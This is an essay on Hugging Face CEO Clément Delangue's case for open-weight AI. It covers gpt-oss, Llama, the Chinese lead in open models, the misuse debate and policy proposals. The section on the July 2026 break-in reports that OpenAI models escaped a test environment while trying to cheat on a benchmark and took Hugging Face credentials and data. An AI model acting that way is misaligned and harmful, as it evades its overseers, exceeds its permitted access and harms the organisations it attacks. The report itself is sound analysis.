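By the autumn of 2026, gpt-oss was no longer close to the most capable models. When Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared the best open and closed models in September, the main open contender was Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Enthusiasm on the Hub had also shifted to other models. 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026) reports that one new Qwen model received a record 13,000-plus likes in its first month. In the snapshot from about September 2025, gpt-oss-120b had 3,850. The comparison is rough because liking a model takes no effort and the Hub has grown since, but most of the best-liked models are now Chinese.

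Events have supported Delangue's enthusiasm for the gpt-oss models more than his hope that they were "the beginning of something big." In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, which adapts the same two models to check content against rules the user writes, but no larger or more capable successor has turned up. The newest entries on OpenAI's list of releases, from late September to early November 2026, are all for closed products, including several versions of GPT-6. No comment by Delangue on the lack of a successor has turned up either.

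OpenAI still had a use for gpt-oss-120b a year after releasing it. In August 2026, it published *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference*, which reports speed tests of a chip it had designed for running AI models. One of the models used in the tests was gpt-oss-120b.

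## Do big-company releases strengthen his case against closed development?

Llama and gpt-oss support part of Delangue's case. OpenAI released a useful open-weight model and kept selling closed ones, and Meta now offers both kinds too. But each company decided alone what to release and when to stop, and Delangue objects to that kind of control.

He makes four main arguments against closed development:

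- It concentrates power. In a 2023 interview with TIME, he said the biggest risk was to have "power and understanding concentrated in the hands of a few".
- It wastes money, because labs that work in secret repeat one another's training runs. American labs are "building in silos", he told CNBC on August 3, 2026, according to Quartz (2026).
- It makes customers dependent on a model they don't control. In February 2026 he put this as "Not your weights, not your brain".
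- It leaves people exposed to attackers who use AI. "Defenders need the same capabilities," he said in July 2026, after an AI agent had broken into his company's systems. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, reported the remark.

### Power and dependence

Releasing weights moves some power away from the largest companies. In a March report on the Hub, Hugging Face (2026) found that independent developers' share of downloads had risen from 17 percent before 2022 to 39 percent in 2025, while industry's share had fallen from about 70 to 37 percent. Many of these developers compress or adapt models that someone else trained, as the people who made the early variations of Llama 3 did. They now have real influence over what ordinary users can run.

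Developers have much less say in what comes next. They can keep using Llama 4, but they can't train a Llama 5, because Meta didn't release the training data or code and few of them could afford the computing power. When Meta announced a closed model in April 2026, they had to wait for its next decision or switch to one of the many open models from other companies. In August 2026, according to Mozilla, eight of the ten models that processed the most text on OpenRouter had open weights, and Chinese companies had built seven of those eight. Developers have the wide choice of open models that Delangue wants, but most of that choice comes from companies other than Meta and OpenAI.

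The two releases give stronger support to his point about dependence. The slogan adapts a saying among bitcoin owners, "not your keys, not your coins". In June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to block the distribution of two Anthropic models, after it heard of a way around the safeguards on one of them. A business that relies on a closed model can suddenly lose it if the developer or a government decides to withdraw it, whereas a copy of gpt-oss on the business's own server keeps working. Llama gives much the same practical security, but with Meta's conditions attached, so gpt-oss fits the slogan better.

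Running a model yourself is harder, though. Mozilla's survey of developers found that open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones, which Mozilla blames on poor tools rather than on the models. The most common complaint, from 27 percent of developers, was the cost of infrastructure and computing. Developers who pay a host to run an open model depend on a supplier again, although they can switch hosts and keep the same model.

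### Silos and the Chinese lead

Delangue was already making the argument about silos in June 2025. TBPN Digest's *Hugging Face CEO Clément Delangue on hitting 10M developers* (2025) summarizes an interview in which he contrasted American labs, which each pay for their own expensive training, with Chinese labs such as DeepSeek, which spread the cost by releasing their work. In July 2026 he claimed that working in the open would bring an order-of-magnitude saving. He gave no figures, so nobody can check the estimate.

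Llama and gpt-oss don't settle the matter. A small company that starts from Llama avoids the large cost of general training. But the labs that spend the most are trying to beat the best existing models, so they are unlikely to start from a weaker one released by a rival. They would save more by learning which methods and data had worked elsewhere and which experiments had failed, and OpenAI shared little of that with gpt-oss. Competition also involves some repeated work, and a lab that had to share every result immediately would have less reason to pay for the experiment.

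Delangue's main evidence comes from China. Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of Hub downloads between February 2025 and February 2026, and American models for 36.5 percent, according to daily.dev's *China is winning the open source AI race*. Lambert and Brand likewise found that Chinese models moved ahead in the summer of 2025 and widened their lead. Developers have made more than 113,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models, and Alibaba's models have more derivatives than Google's and Meta's combined. Delangue celebrated Llama 3 by counting its variations, and by that measure Meta is now far behind Alibaba.

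The size of the Chinese lead is less certain than its existence. A study by MIT and Hugging Face, reported by Voronoi, found that China had 17.1 percent of downloads and the United States 15.8 percent between August 2024 and August 2025. The two periods overlap by about six months, and growth alone is unlikely to explain such different shares. A more likely explanation is that the higher percentages leave out models from individuals or scattered groups with no clear home country, which account for about half of all downloads in Hugging Face's longer-term data.

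On CNBC, Delangue said he "wouldn't be surprised" if Chinese developers began to dominate at the frontier, among the most capable models of any kind, by the end of 2026 or in 2027.

According to Mozilla's figures for September 1, 2026, the best open model trailed the best closed one by five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The average gap is eight points, or about four months of progress. Mozilla also used data from METR, a research group that measures the length of tasks AI models can complete, based on how long those tasks take a person. By this measure, open models were 4.4 months behind, but the length of task they could complete was doubling every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued, open models would catch up about 11 months after the measurement, which fits the later part of Delangue's forecast.

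Both trends may not continue. Mozilla notes that the gap "resets every release cycle", and the closed labs started a new cycle almost immediately. A September 3 newsletter by Forlini (2026) included OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra among the launches. With less than four weeks of 2026 left, the earlier date looks very unlikely, but 2027 is possible.

Even a clear Chinese lead would not prove that openness produced it. US officials accuse Chinese companies of copying American frontier models, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). If they are even partly right, some of China's progress in open models depends on work that closed American labs paid for, and Delangue's comparison overstates how much sharing contributed.

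Delangue concludes that American companies should release more open models. In August 2025 he signed a call for this, the ATOM Project (American Truly Open Models). Nathan Lambert started the campaign, which called for an American lab with at least 10,000 advanced AI chips to build models that anyone could use and modify. Slashdot, quoting the Washington Post, names Delangue as a supporter, and The ATOM Project lists him first among its notable signatories. It's FOSS's *Can America Catch Up?* lists OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, among the other supporters.

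OpenAI released gpt-oss the same week. It was downloaded widely, which suggests that an American company can win developers back from Chinese competitors when it releases a good open model. But OpenAI has not followed it with a more capable one, and a lab set up to release open models would have had more reason to.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into part of Hugging Face's internal systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reported that the agent had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but that the company had found no sign of tampering with public models. On July 21 OpenAI said that its own models had escaped from a test environment and carried out the attack while trying to cheat on a benchmark.

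Hugging Face wanted to use AI to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events. Its staff first tried leading closed models through commercial APIs, but the providers' safety filters, which could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, blocked the material. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on Hugging Face's own machines. They finished in hours what would usually take days, and no sensitive data left the company. Delangue later said they had used an Nvidia version of the model, a detail missing from the disclosure.

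Delangue responded that no company could solve AI safety alone and "in secret", according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). He also praised OpenAI's help in investigating the breach. On August 2, in CBS News' *Hugging Face CEO Clément Delangue on "Face the Nation with Margaret Brennan"* (2026), he called the incident a clear example that preventing releases "doesn't really work", because the models had done the damage before their release.

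He is right that a rule covering only releases would not have stopped this attack, but withholding a model is still useful. OpenAI still held the weights, so it could restrict the models or repair the test environment. If it had already published the weights, other people could have used the same models for deliberate attacks, and OpenAI could not have taken the weights back.

The refusals are better evidence for him, though they resulted from the providers' policies rather than from closed weights themselves. A provider could verify security teams and give them a less restricted version, but the teams would still have to send it sensitive data and wait for approval during an emergency. "Open models let us do that work without asking anyone's permission," Delangue told Fortune, and that advantage is real. His company was more cautious in its disclosure, writing that the episode was "not an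 argument against safety measures on hosted models".

This was also a single case, and the defender was unusually well equipped. One reader commented under the disclosure that Hugging Face had powerful hardware to spare, and asked whether a much smaller model would be any use to "the little guys and gals". To judge whether open models make people safer overall, researchers would also have to count the attacks those models make possible. Before OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face itself had named an unrestricted open-weight model as one possible source of the attack.

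Neither Llama nor gpt-oss appears in the company's account. Z.ai had released GLM-5.2 only about a month earlier, and the model reportedly matched recent ones from Anthropic and OpenAI. gpt-oss was almost a year old. Investigators who need a model close to the best available can't rely on American companies that release a strong open one only occasionally.

### Can released weights do too much harm?

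Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that open-weight models become harder to control as they grow more capable, because nobody can revoke or update released weights. Supporters of open models accept that premise. Nvidia's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, which Hugging Face and Meta signed in July 2026, concedes that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace. Google and OpenAI signed within days, though both mostly sell closed models, but Anthropic did not.

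Delangue's main reply, which he gave to CBS, is that the danger comes from very powerful systems facing weak defenses, and that the world is usually safer when the two sides are more evenly matched. This is plausible in cybersecurity, where a model that finds a flaw for an attacker can also find it for the owner, who can then fix it. It is less convincing where defense is slow. A defender with the same model as someone planning a biological attack would still need months or years to develop and distribute a vaccine.

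He has also compared restricting models to tying everyone's hands. In a remark collected on CEOInterviews.AI's page *Clement Delangue*, he argued that society prevents most harm because it is immoral, not because it is hard to do. That is a good argument against treating every user as a suspect. But laws deter people who expect to be caught, and they work best when one person can do only limited damage. A sufficiently capable model could make people less likely to expect to be caught and increase the damage one person can do.

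gpt-oss offers a partial answer that Delangue could make more of. It passed OpenAI's misuse tests before its release, which shows that a developer can examine the worst case in advance and refuse to publish a model that fails. This supports releasing models like gpt-oss. It does little for the claim that companies should also release their most capable models, which might not pass the same test.

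In 2023 Delangue told TIME that the Hub let developers share a model with only some people, for example for research, and said his company was trying to allow "safer releases". He was arguing for choosing the right degree of access, which leaves more room for caution than his statements in 2026 do.

His critics also point out that he profits from openness. Stan (2026), in *American models broke into Hugging Face*, called the argument about silos "convenient for a company whose entire business is hosting open models", though she added that it was hard to dismiss after the break-in. Delangue does not appear to have replied directly to this criticism. On CNBC he predicted that AI cybersecurity would become a huge market in which "probably open models will be kings". OpenAI and Anthropic, for their part, make money from exclusive access to their models, and both were preparing to go public when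 Axios reported on the letter. These motives are a good reason to ask both sides for evidence, and Delangue has supplied very little about the harm silos do.

### What he has asked for, and what he has said since the Nvidia deal

The Trump administration was considering a ban on open models when the break-in happened, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026). By September it had decided against one, according to Mozilla.

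On CBS, Delangue asked for mandatory disclosure whenever an AI agent carries out a cyberattack. He also wanted outsiders to see the agent's traces, the record of what engineers asked it to do and the steps it then took, so they could tell a human mistake from a fault in the model. He said such attacks must remain illegal and the companies behind the agents must be accountable. Asked about a bipartisan bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down dangerous models, he did not endorse it and said wider access was the better solution. Such an order could stop a model on its developer's servers but not copies that people had already downloaded.

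Disclosure is his most persuasive proposal because it would help whether or not companies release weights. The July attack also shows the need for it. A headline on Fortune's *Open Source* page contrasted Hugging Face's in-depth report on the attack with the "7 bullets" OpenAI had provided.

Delangue's company agreed to join Nvidia on September 3 because, he said, it needed "more compute, more support... more visibility" (quoted on The Stack's *Open Source* page). Less than three weeks later, he told the UN Security Council, "The biggest risk is not powerful AI. It's asymmetry of powerful AI." He meant asymmetry between attackers and defenders, and between a few companies or countries and everyone else. He asked for clearer reporting of incidents and wider access to open-source tools. At the same meeting, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio called for licensing of frontier AI, according to Stanciuc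 (2026), in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*. Licensing could stop a dangerous model before anyone used it, while Delangue's reporting rule would apply only after something had gone wrong. But licensing would also give governments and large companies more control over who can build AI, and Delangue has warned that too much government intervention could concentrate power.

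The sale makes Delangue's position harder to defend, since it hands the main distribution site for open models to the dominant maker of AI chips. When Jensen Huang resigned in November, Delangue called it a sad day and promised to fight harder than ever for open-source AI, according to IT168's *英伟达最新表态：黄仁勋辞职后，开源AI的策略不变* (2026). Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said its plans for open models and for Hugging Face had not changed.

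Lambert was less confident in *Open-source AI without Jensen* (2026). He wrote that Nvidia still had a financial reason to support open models, since it does not want to depend on a few customers who might design their own chips. But he expected the generous funding to end, because it had been Huang's personal bet. Huang's return on December 1 makes that less likely for now, but Nvidia's support could still change with its leadership, as Meta's changed with Zuckerberg's plans.
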